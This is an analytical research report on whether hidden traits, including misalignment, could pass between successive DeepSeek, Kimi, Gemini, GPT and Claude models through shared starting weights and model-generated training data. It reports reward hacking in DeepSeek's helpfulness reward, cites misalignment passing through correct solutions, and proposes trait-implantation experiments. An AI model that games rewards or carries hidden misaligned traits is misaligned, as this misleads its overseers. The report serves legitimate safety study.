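DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 samples used for R1. None of them shares a checkpoint with V3-Base, so comparing them with R1 is a rough natural experiment. A habit that appears in R1 and all six smaller models probably comes from visible content in the samples. If only R1 has the habit, it could come from hidden patterns in the samples, or from R1's size, base model or final reinforcement learning stage. The fairest comparison would use the version of R1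 from just before that stage.

Some of R1's teachers did not share its origin. The ordinary answers that DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning set came largely from V2.5, which shares no initialization with V3 or R1 because V3-Base started from random weights. V3-Base was also trained on answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that it pretrained only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of the web pages contained a significant number of these answers.

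### V3 as a judge

DeepSeek also used V3's judgments to train R1. To build a reward model for helpfulness, it showed V3 pairs of answers and had it choose the better one. DeepSeek repeated each comparison four times with the answers in random order, averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. The reward model trained on these pairs then scored R1's answers during reinforcement learning.

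DeepSeek found that prolonged training on this reward led to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without getting better at its task. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. A flaw in V3's judgement could have reached R1 through this reward, although DeepSeek doesn't attribute the reward hacking to V3's choices.

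### Habits that return without hidden patterns

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek filtered mixed-language reasoning out of R1's two fine-tuning sets and had V3 translate the reasoning in the first set into the language of the question. Language mixing still appeared during R1's reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used a reward for consistent language to suppress it. Someone who knew only that DeepSeek had filtered the habit out of the data and that it had come back might suspect subliminal learning.

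A simpler explanation is that R1 could have started mixing languages even without training on R1-Zero's text. V3-Base trained mostly on Chinese and English, which DeepSeek suggests caused the mixing in R1-Zero, and R1 started from the same base model and went through similar reinforcement learning. The mixing also appeared when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on the same first fine-tuning set. Because that model does not share an initialization with R1-Zero, a signal that depends on identical weights is an unlikely cause.

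Overlong reasoning has lasted even longer. DeepSeek reported overthinking in the internal R1, listed it among the released R1's limitations and said a year later that V3.2 often checks its own work redundantly. But R1-Zero learned to reason at increasing length from reinforcement learning alone, without imitating any model's answers, so each generation could have acquired this tendency from its own training.

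### V3.1: the same base after 6% more pretraining

V3.1 combines V3's quick answers and R1's long reasoning in one model. According to DeepSeek's model card on Hugging Face, V3.1's base extends "the original V3 base checkpoint" with longer versions of the two training phases that had lengthened V3's context. The 32,000-token phase grew tenfold to 630 billion training tokens, and the 128,000-token phase grew 3.3-fold to 209 billion. Both increases are consistent with V3's published settings, which imply about 63 billion tokens per phase.

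The total is 839 billion tokens, or 5.7% of V3's 14.8 trillion. This extension is small compared with Kimi K2.5's second full-length pretraining run, and far smaller than the 91% extension between the most distant Pythia checkpoints.

The card doesn't specify whether the extension began before or after V3's long-context phases. Since it describes longer versions of those phases, V3.1 probably branched off before them. R1-Zero generated answers of up to 65,536 tokens, so it must have started from a version that could already handle long text. If V3.1 did branch off earlier, the V3-Base that became V3 and R1 isn't a direct ancestor of V3.1's base. Both would descend from the checkpoint at the end of the main pretraining run, separated by about 965 billion tokens of later training, equal to 6.5% of the main run's total.

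Even these percentages may overstate the drift, because DeepSeek used a low learning rate for such phases. Most of V3's pretraining ran at $2.2\times10^{-4}$, while its long-context phases ran at $7.3\times10^{-6}$, about a thirtieth as high. According to the card, V3.1 followed V3's method, but the card doesn't give a learning rate. If V3.1 used the same rate, the learning rates of all its steps would sum to only about 0.2% of the total for V3's pretraining. This sum is a poor measure of distance, because large steps early in training often cancel out while small steps in a consistent direction accumulate, but it does suggest that V3.1's base is close to V3's in weights.

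DeepSeek does not name any model that generated V3.1's post-training data. The model card says only that improvements to post-training made the model better at using tools and acting as an agent. The natural candidates for teachers are V3-0324 and R1-0528, which V3.1 replaced and which the card compares it with. In its reasoning mode, V3.1 gives answers about as good as R1-0528's, and gives them faster. This is equally consistent with training on shortened versions of R1-0528's reasoning and with training on new data generated from V3.1's own base.

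V3.1 is therefore a successor built on an extended base, and its teacher is unknown. If V3 or the released R1 generated some of its training data, that model and V3.1 would share an initialization in the loose sense, with a modest drift between their starting points. The drift would be zero if every teacher came from V3.1's own base.

### V3.2 continues the line, and V4 probably starts a new one

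V3.2 added a faster form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of the text. DeepSeek first trained only the new component on 2.1 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion more. If V3.1-Terminus has the same base as V3.1, V3.2's base has had about 1.78 trillion tokens of training since V3's main pretraining run, or 12% as many as that run used. This time DeepSeek gives the learning rate, which is again $7.3\times10^{-6}$.

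DeepSeek also gave an experimental version of V3.2 the same post-training strategy as V3.1-Terminus, to compare the two forms of attention. People who compared the two models' answers rated them about equally. Applying the same recipe to two closely related base models would be expected to produce similar results, so the similarity is weak evidence that either model learned from the other's text. For V3.2's final post-training, DeepSeek fine-tuned specialist models from V3.2's own base and used them to generate data for the general model, which is another case of strict shared initialization.

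V4 almost certainly began from new weights. DeepSeek released it in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, and pretrained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. The larger is more than twice V3's size and the smaller less than half, so neither can simply have continued training V3's weights. A developer can enlarge an old model before training it further, but that would not explain the smaller version, and V4's pretraining used more than twice as many tokens as V3's.

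The third-party comparison *DeepSeek V4* calls V4 a "from-scratch run". It also describes V3.2 as about 946 billion tokens of training on top of V3, leaving out the 839 billion added for V3.1, so it is not enough on its own to establish that V4 was trained from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has a section on designs inherited from V3, but reusing a design does not carry over any learned weights. DeepSeek's model card for V4 names public and licensed data as the two main sources for pretraining. Public web pages from 2025 and 2026 could contain a great deal of text by V3 and R1, but any hidden patterns in that text would have to affect a model that shares no checkpoint with V3 or R1.

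### Judging the links

| Teacher | Student | Shared initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Internal R1, through expert models | V3 | Unknown |
| V2.5 | V3, and R1 through reused data | None |
| R1-Zero | The intermediate R1 checkpoint | Strict |
| The intermediate R1 checkpoint | R1 | Strict |
| V3 | R1 | Strict |
| Not established | V3-0324 and R1-0528 | Unknown |
| Not named | V3.1 | Unknown; loose if the teacher was V3 or the released R1 |
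| Not established | V3.1-Terminus | Unknown |
| Models fine-tuned from V3.2's base | V3.2 | Strict |
| Any of the models above | V4, if it trained on their text | Almost certainly none |

All the documented strict links are between models that DeepSeek built on one base at nearly the same time. DeepSeek has not documented such a link from V3 or R1 to V3.1, the link that would matter most for inheritance across releases.

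### A test with the public base models

Researchers could test whether a trait could have passed from V3 to V3.1 without knowing what DeepSeek did, because the weights of both V3-Base and V3.1-Base are public. They could fine-tune a copy of V3-Base to have some trait, have it write correct solutions to mathematics problems, and train two students on those solutions, one starting from V3-Base and the other from V3.1-Base. Comparing the two students' gains in the trait, each measured against its own control, would show how much the extra 839 billion tokens strengthened or weakened the transfer.

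This pair has clear advantages over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. DeepSeek has stated the common origin and the amount of added training, and anyone can measure the distance between the two sets of weights. The architecture is the same, and the test could start from the base models, before separate post-training makes them diverge further. The test would also be much closer to real post-training than one that uses number sequences. The Pythia results suggest that some transfer would still occur after such a small amount of added training, and they don't rule out that V3.1-Base might be the more receptive student, but V3 has over 4,000 times as many parameters as the Pythia model tested.

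The size of the models makes the test awkward but not prohibitively expensive. DeepSeek reports that V3's pretraining took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, and it prices a GPU hour at $2. At that rate, one pass over a dataset as large as R1's would take about 780 GPU hours and cost around $1,600. Two passes for each of the two students and their two controls would cost about $12,400. Longer texts, less efficient software, preparing the teachers and generating their data would all add to the cost. A first experiment could use a much smaller dataset, but a negative result would be hard to interpret if full fine-tuning needs a large one.

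## Kimi K2 and K2.5: a successor after a second full-length pretraining run

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has documented that K2.5, released in January 2026, started from K2's pretrained weights and trained on responses that K2 wrote. Between those two steps, Moonshot gave the language model a second pretraining run about as long as the first. DeepSeek extended V3's base by less than 6% to make V3.1, and no documentation shows that V3.1 trained on V3's responses. After a second pretraining run as long as Moonshot's, it is unclear whether the two models still share an initialization in any sense that matters for hidden transfer.

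### What Moonshot added and what it carried over

K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its layers contain many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. About 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. In a final phase of 460 billion tokens, Moonshot lowered the learning rate and introduced longer documents. The design resembles DeepSeek-V3's, but K2 has 50% more experts and half as many attention heads, so it can't simply be V3 with more training.

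The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes three further stages before post-training.

| Stage | Tokens | Weights that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vision training | About 1 trillion | Vision encoder, then briefly the layers connecting it to K2 |
| Joint pretraining on text, images and video | 15 trillion | Vision encoder and language model |
| Long-context midtraining | 500 billion, then 200 billion | Vision encoder and language model |

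The main new component in K2.5 is a vision encoder, which turns images and video into vectors the language model can process alongside text. Moonshot started it from SigLIP, an existing image model, and first trained it with a much smaller language model, so K2's weights did not change at that stage. K2.5's language model is K2's, with the same number of layers and experts, trained further on about 15.7 trillion tokens, slightly more than in K2's main run.

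Moonshot describes K2.5's starting point in two ways. The K2.5 report mentions a "near-end Kimi K2 checkpoint", while *Kimi K2.5* on Hugging Face (2026), a copy of the model card, names K2-Base, the base model that Moonshot released. If K2.5 branched off just before K2's final phase, it started from an earlier checkpoint than K2-Base, but the difference would be small because that phase made up only 3% of K2's pretraining.

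### K2 and K2 Thinking wrote fine-tuning responses

For K2.5's supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot generated candidate responses with K2, K2 Thinking (which reasons at length before it answers), and a set of in-house expert models. K2.5 is therefore an extended-base successor with a named predecessor among its teachers. Moonshot calls the resulting dataset large but doesn't publish its size or the share each model generated.

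The K2.5 report also gives little detail about filtering, mentioning only human annotation and "multi-stage verification". The process follows K2's, which the Kimi Team describes more fully in the earlier report. For K2, human or model judges evaluated the candidate responses, and in simulated tool-use tasks a model judge kept only the attempts that met the task's success criteria. Checks like these remove wrong or poor answers but would not necessarily remove a hidden signal, since Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through correct solutions.

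K2.5's supervised fine-tuning used only text, with image operations such as cropping written as Python code, so being text models did not limit how much of the dataset K2 and K2 Thinking could write. Moonshot chose this approach after preliminary experiments in which fine-tuning on text and images together gave much worse results on visual tasks, possibly because the company lacked good visual examples.

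The starting weights of the teachers are less certain. Moonshot groups K2 Thinking with K2-Base on Hugging Face, which suggests it came from the same base, but the K2.5 report does not confirm this or give the origin of the in-house experts. If Moonshot made those experts from K2.5's extended base, as DeepSeek did with the specialists for V3.2, there would be no drift between them and their student.

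The reinforcement learning that followed seems to have weakened K2.5's habit of reasoning at unnecessary length. The finished model uses fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on six of the seven reasoning benchmarks for which the Kimi Team compares them, for example 25,000 instead of 30,000 on AIME 2025. But Moonshot knew about this habit and designed a reward to discourage it. Without such a reward, an unnoticed trait would fade only if other training happened to work against it.

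### Synthetic text elsewhere in training

Synthetic text also went into K2's own pretraining. Moonshot used an unnamed language model to rewrite documents in different styles and from different perspectives, then checked that each version kept the original meaning. In a test on an early K2 checkpoint, training once on each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 23.8% for ten passes over the original text. Moonshot rewrote each of the larger collections in the final run at most twice. It also turned mathematical documents into study notes.

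Moonshot prepared most of K2.5's pretraining text by K2's methods, so the second run probably contained rewritten documents too. The model that rewrote them is again unknown, which matters because if K2 did the rewriting, K2.5 began training on its predecessor's text at or very near their common checkpoint, before the second run had moved the weights. The drift that separates K2.5 from K2's fine-tuning responses would offer no protection that early. Unnamed models also wrote some of the image captions, but Moonshot strictly limited these in the joint run to avoid teaching K2.5 false details. Moonshot doesn't identify the source of the long chains of thought used in midtraining, though K2 Thinking is an obvious candidate.

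K2.5 also trained on its own successful attempts. After a round of reinforcement learning on visual tasks, Moonshot fine-tuned the model again on its good attempts and used the result in later reinforcement learning. The teacher was K2.5 at an earlier point in post-training, so the drift is small or zero. In another part of training, K2.5 learned to split a task among frozen copies of earlier checkpoints. It received their reports, but Moonshot excluded the copies' text from the training objective, so K2.5 did not learn to imitate it.

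| Model that supplied text or judgements | Role in K2.5's training | Common checkpoint with K2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| K2 | Fine-tuning responses, checking answers to visual puzzles | Yes, from before the second run |
| K2 Thinking | Fine-tuning responses | Probably, from before the second run |
| In-house experts | Fine-tuning responses | Not disclosed |
| Unnamed models | Captions, probably rewritten documents | Not disclosed |
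| K2.5 during reinforcement learning | Successful attempts for further fine-tuning | Yes, with little or no drift |

A habit that K2 and K2.5 share could also come from similar grading. During reinforcement learning, K2 ranked its own answers to open-ended questions against written criteria, some of which described the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have. For K2.5, Moonshot used reward models that apply its "internal value criteria". If the two sets of criteria overlap, they could produce the same habit in both models without K2.5 learning it from K2's text.

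### Why 15 trillion tokens is not a measure of drift

K2.5's language model had completed the whole second run by the time it trained on K2's fine-tuning responses. The number of tokens in that run doesn't show that its weights had moved about as far from K2's as K2's had from their random starting values, because the distance also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the data.

K2's optimizer, a variant of one called Muon, updates each weight matrix $W$ by

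$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,(O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $O_t$ is the direction that the recent data favours. The optimizer rescales $O_t$ to a fixed overall size, so the learning rate sets the length of each step whether the gradient is large or small. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For K2, $\lambda$ was 0.1. After $N$ steps at a constant learning rate, the weights are

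$$W_N = (1-\eta\lambda)^N\,W_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{N}(1-\eta\lambda)^{N-t}\,O_t.$$

The first part is what remains of the starting weights $W_0$, and the second is what the new training has added. K2 trained on 67 million tokens per step, so training on 15 trillion tokens at that batch size would take about 224,000 steps. The table shows the results for a run of that length at three learning rates from K2's pretraining.

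| Learning rate | When K2 used it | Sum of learning rates over 15 trillion tokens | Fraction of starting weights left, $(1-\eta\lambda)^N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | First 10 trillion tokens | 44.8 | 1% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | End of the main run | 4.5 | 64% |
| $7\times10^{-6}$ | End of the final phase | 1.6 | 85% |

The same number of tokens therefore allows nearly 29 times as much movement at the highest rate as at the lowest. The 1% in the first row is not the share of K2 that would survive in K2.5, because each update depends on the current weights and can rebuild what weight decay removes. Updates largely have to do this for the model to keep its abilities. But a model whose weights have been almost entirely rebuilt shares an initialization with its predecessor in a much weaker sense than one that retains 85% of the original weights.

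Moonshot does not give the learning rate or the batch size for the second run, so outsiders can't tell which row comes closest. Teaching a text model to understand images probably required a learning rate above the lowest one. The effect can be uneven even within one model's training. The final phase of K2's first run contained 3% of the pretraining tokens but contributed only about 0.2% of the summed learning rates.

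The data determines how much of this movement adds up. Taking 224,000 equal steps in the same direction would move the weights 224,000 step lengths, while the expected distance for steps in random directions would be about $\sqrt{224{,}000}$, or 473. More text of the kind K2 had already learned from would produce many updates that cancel out. New kinds of data are more likely to move the weights consistently in a new direction, and K2.5's second run added images, video and a larger share of code.

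In some of Moonshot's smaller experiments, introducing images partway through pretraining caused a model's performance on text to fall before recovering. The Kimi Team attributes the drop to disruption of the model's established representations of language. Introducing images from the start avoided it. K2's language model had trained only on text until the joint run, so it may have gone through something similar, although Moonshot trained the connecting layers first to ease the transition. Even if its text scores recovered, that would not show that its earlier internal structure had returned.

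Knowing the exact distance between the two sets of weights would not be enough to tell whether traits transfer, because transfer also depends on how the student's outputs respond to the trait's direction after the weights have drifted. Pythia students still acquired preferences after up to 91% more pretraining than their teachers, which is close to K2.5's additional pretraining in relative length. But the Pythia students' pretraining data had not changed, and the models were thousands of times smaller than K2.5.

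### What researchers could still test

Moonshot released both the base and post-trained weights of K2, but only the post-trained weights of K2.5. In May 2026, its Hugging Face page listed no base model for K2.5 or its successor, K2.6. Researchers therefore can't train matched students from the two bases, as they could with V3 and V3.1. They can compare K2-Base with the language model inside the post-trained K2.5, but the difference will include the effects of both the second pretraining run and K2.5's post-training.

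They could also repeat the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiment, using a K2 model with an implanted trait as the teacher and the finished K2.5 as the student. That experiment lacked a second student to separate the effect of a common checkpoint from that of the architecture. DeepSeek-V3 could be that student, because its design is similar to K2's but it was pretrained separately. They would also need to train V3 on the output of a teacher made from V3 itself, to show that it can acquire the trait at all. The comparison would still be imperfect, because K2 and V3 have different numbers of experts and attention heads.

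### K2.6 and K3

Moonshot discloses less about K2.6, released in April 2026. K2.5's model card gives its starting weights, but the introduction in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* does not. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* (2026), the model card on NVIDIA's hosting service, lists the K2.5 paper as K2.6's technical report, and Moonshot puts the two models, which are about the same size, in one collection. K2.6 therefore probably started from K2.5, but it isn't clear whether it started from K2.5's base or the finished model. If it was the finished model, K2.6 could have inherited traits from K2.5's post-training directly through the weights. Moonshot has not disclosed which models, if any, generated K2.6's training data.

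K3 seems to have been trained from scratch. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. It also has a new form of attention and 896 experts, of which 16 are active for each token. The abstract does not identify the starting weights, but Moonshot could not have made such a model just by continuing to train K2.5. Third-party research notes on the full report, published as *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, describe even the vision encoder as trained from scratch.

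Moonshot has published K3's weights and, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, its methods for collecting training data, but not the datasets. It is not established whether K2.5 or K2.6 wrote any of the data. According to the third-party notes, K3 also had other teachers. After supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to make nine experts for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort, then trained K3 on text that K3 wrote and the experts scored. If the experts started from the fine-tuned K3, as the order of the stages suggests, their weights are much closer to K3's than those of any earlier Kimi model.

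## Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: what model cards and EU training summaries disclose

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and disclose far less than DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which release their models' weights and describe the training in long technical reports. Outsiders learn about successive versions mainly from model cards and from the public summaries of training content that EU law now requires. A model card, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card, describes a model, its intended uses and its safety tests. OpenAI has used its EU summaries to name earlier GPT models that generated data for later ones. All three companies say so little about starting weights that their statements are consistent with several different training histories.

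### What Google means by "based on"

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, includes a "Model dependencies" field in its model cards. In that field, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the next version "is based on Gemini 3 Pro".

The phrase doesn't prove that Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro by continuing to train Gemini 3 Pro, though that is plausible for an update released three months later. Google repeats the phrase in the same card under architecture, training data, hardware and software. Under hardware, it can only mean that the older card's description still applies.

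Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) also describes its model as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite is a cheap, fast model for high-volume tasks such as translation. It costs $0.25 per million input tokens and writes 363 tokens per second. Google doesn't publish its size, but it is probably much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and a small network can't simply continue from a large one's weights. Google could have cut parts out of Gemini 3 Pro and retrained the rest, or trained a separate small model on Gemini 3 Pro's output. "Based on" would fit either method, although only the first would carry over any of Gemini 3 Pro's weights.

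Google uses the same words for an image generator in the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) and for a robotics model that Google DeepMind (2026) describes as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The cards don't confirm that Google made either model by continuing from existing weights, though that would be a sensible way to do it.

The safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are a little more informative. On five automated evaluations of safety and tone, it differed from Gemini 3 Pro by at most 0.33 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 10.4 points, though Google revises its evaluations and warns against comparing results between cards. A model trained further from Gemini 3 Pro's finished weights would probably behave this similarly, but so would one that shared only its base model and went through the same post-training.

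The Gemini 3 Pro card also lists AI-generated synthetic data among the training data, but Google doesn't name the model that generated it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Google refers readers back to that card, so the generator is unnamed there too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the index of all its cards, gives 18 November 2025 as the last update of the Gemini 3 Pro card, so that card can't cover any data Google produced for Gemini 3.1 Pro over the following three months. If Gemini 3 Pro wrote some of the newer model's training data, readers couldn't learn this from either card.

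The index also lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google updated on 13 October 2026. The listing contains only the name and date, so it does not establish Argon's dependencies or the source of any synthetic data.

### What the EU requires

Google's field has the same name as one in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content using this template.

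Under "Model dependencies", a provider must name any model that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, if that older model was "already placed on the Union market". Developers often sell only finished assistants and keep the base models under them private. Suppose a company releases assistant A in the EU, then gives A's private base model more pretraining and makes assistant B from the result. On a literal reading, the company has nothing to declare, because it did not modify A and never put the base on the market. If it had fine-tuned A's finished weights to make B, it would have to name A. The form can therefore identify finished-model successors, but not same-base or extended-base successors whose base model was never released.

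The section on synthetic data covers training a model directly on another model's outputs. The Commission's examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so an older model that only scores a newer one's answers should count too. Using a model to clean or enrich data does not count. The Commission's examples of enrichment include text descriptions of images, so a provider would not have to report captions like those Moonshot's unnamed models wrote for K2.5. The rule is less clear about web pages that a model has rewritten.

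A provider must name a model that generated training data only if that model is on the market. For an unreleased model, general information is enough. This leaves a large gap, because some of the teachers closest to their students are unreleased checkpoints. For R1, DeepSeek used an intermediate checkpoint to generate most of the fine-tuning text. A developer that did the same could describe the checkpoint only as an internal model.

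The form also has no field for how much text each model generated or at what stage of training the developer used it. Providers report their total text in one of three bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Kimi K2, with 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, and K2.5, with about twice that, would both fall in the top band. An outsider could not use the form to estimate how far a new model had drifted from an old one.

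These omissions reflect the purpose of the form, which is mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The Commission explicitly protects trade secrets. It mentions that the public might want to know about distillation, but treats this as a matter of competition between companies.

The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

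### OpenAI names earlier GPT models as teachers

OpenAI's system cards give little information about which models supplied training data. OpenAI (2026) lists the training data for GPT-5.5 as public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The GPT-5.6 system card has the same list, and neither list mentions text from an older model.

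The EU summaries do. The following table combines three that OpenAI published in 2026: *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | On the EU market from | Latest training data | OpenAI models named as generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | August 2025 | GPT-5, the o-series, the GPT-4 family |
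| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

OpenAI confirms that it trains new models on data from their immediate predecessors. Its lists of models may be incomplete, since it introduces each with "including". It also used specialized internal models and unnamed models from other companies to produce examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI doesn't disclose the amounts of data. The form covers AI feedback as well as text, so a named model might have provided judgements instead of examples.

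OpenAI states that each of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", the same words Google uses for Gemini 3 Pro. This may not mean that training began from random weights, although it sounds as if it does. The Next Web called GPT-5.5 the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If that is right, GPT-5.2 must have reused an older base, so OpenAI's statement is compatible with a reused base and doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 or Astra started from random weights. If The Next Web is wrong, the statement could mean that all three models did.

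OpenAI reports training GPT-5.5 on more than 1 million hours of video, and GPT-5.2 on between 10,000 and 1 million hours. This suggests that GPT-5.5 had a good deal of new large-scale training, but continued pretraining from an earlier checkpoint would explain the increase as well as training from scratch would.

GPT-5.2 may be OpenAI's clearest example of a model that reuses an earlier base and trains on text from its predecessors. If The Next Web is right about the base, at least one of the teacher models OpenAI names could share a checkpoint with GPT-5.2, but outsiders can't tell which one or how much training separates the two.

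According to the GPT-5.5 summary, GPT-5.4 generated synthetic data for GPT-5.5. It may therefore have written some of the goblin mentions that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, although OpenAI doesn't say who or what wrote them.

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. If those models scored Astra's answers, their preferences could have shaped its habits. "Supervising" could also mean watching the training run for faults, which would have much less effect on Astra's behaviour. Axios also reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. That could describe either a new pretraining run or a very large amount of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

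*GPT 6*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, estimates that Astra's training began in about January 2026 and that pretraining ended in about July. GPT-5.5 was on the market for the last three months of that period, so text it generated could have entered Astra's pretraining as well as its post-training. But these dates are outside guesses, and OpenAI doesn't say at what stage it used the synthetic data.

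OpenAI applies each summary to the named model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", without listing those releases. The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if the content is identical, but it wants the provider to specify each version. OpenAI also doesn't define "model lifecycle", so the phrase doesn't establish which models share weights. If GPT-5.4 were known to belong to GPT-5.2's lifecycle, for example, the two models would probably share a base.

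### Gemma 4 and its Gemini teachers

Google states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data for Gemma 4, a family of open models. It adds that it "may use" fine-tuned versions of internal models, without naming any.

Google again denies that Gemma 4 is a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. It then describes each later member of the family as "based on Gemma 4", with examples ranging from E2B to a model with 31 billion parameters. This range of sizes is further evidence that Google doesn't use "based on" only for models that continue from the same weights.

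Gemini 3 and Gemma 4 are separate product lines, so Gemma 4 is not a successor to its Gemini teachers. If Gemma 4 started from random weights, it shares no checkpoint with them, and any hidden transfer would have to be the weaker kind that Tang and colleagues found between unrelated models.

The summary also shows that an early knowledge cutoff doesn't rule out training on the output of a much newer model. Google gives January 2025, which is Gemma 4's knowledge cutoff, as the latest date on which it collected training data. Gemini 3 Pro has the same cutoff, so it must have finished training after that date, and any text it generated for Gemma 4 must be later still. The date Google gives evidently doesn't cover the synthetic data.

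### Anthropic discloses less about both

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "Not applicable" under "Model dependencies". If Anthropic had made Opus 5 by fine-tuning its already released predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, the form would have required it to name that model, provided Opus 4.8 was on the EU market. The entry is therefore evidence that Anthropic did not fine-tune the finished Opus 4.8 to make Opus 5, but it is not evidence against the two models sharing an unreleased base model, with or without further pretraining.

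The wording of Anthropic's system cards doesn't show whether a model started from an earlier model's weights. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8" in that model's *System Card* (2026), and uses the same expression for Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 in another document, also called *System Card* (2026). By contrast, it introduces Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of "a new large language model". But a company can call any better product an upgrade, and a model that is new to customers can contain an old base. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two forms of one model, so neither had to inherit anything from the other.

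The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on openness, draws on the Claude 4 system card and lists internally generated synthetic data among the kinds of data Anthropic acquires. For Opus 5, DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic used some data that other models had generated. Those models probably include earlier Claude models, but this is not established, because the article doesn't name them and describes Anthropic's training methods as undisclosed.

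### Safety tests of one model and risks to the next

A developer could assess how a model's output would affect later models before training them on it, but Google's cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro report no results of this kind. The cards cover five areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; and misalignment. The misalignment tests measure stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances). Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results on the other tasks were uneven, and it stayed below Google's alert threshold.

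For Flash-Lite, Google relied on its frontier safety tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It argued that Flash-Lite, as a less capable model, was also unlikely to reach a dangerous level of capability. This is reasonable for skills such as hacking, but the argument would not work for inherited traits, because a small model can have a bad habit that a larger model lacks.

In its system cards, Anthropic rates Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. These overall ratings don't show whether Anthropic considered that a model's output could change its successors. A tendency too weak to matter in one model might still deserve attention if that model will write a large part of the next one's training data.

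### How researchers grade the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects the EU summaries and grades them using a method developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Under the lab's *Methodology*, a summary is transparent if its information is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and useful if people affected by the training can understand it and act on what they learn.

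The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that researchers have found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It lists another 46 models that they think need a summary but for which they could not find one.

| Company | Grades of its main models (transparency / usefulness) | Missing summaries | Examples of models without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: C+ / C | 14 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
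| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Astra: C+ / D+ | 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 and Mythos 5: C / D+ | 6 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 |

The three companies account for 24 of the 46 missing summaries. The Lab calls this list preliminary and says finding the documents is its greatest difficulty, so some of these summaries may exist. OpenAI, for instance, may regard GPT-5.6 Sol as a later release that an existing summary covers. Gemini 4 Argon is on none of the Lab's lists.

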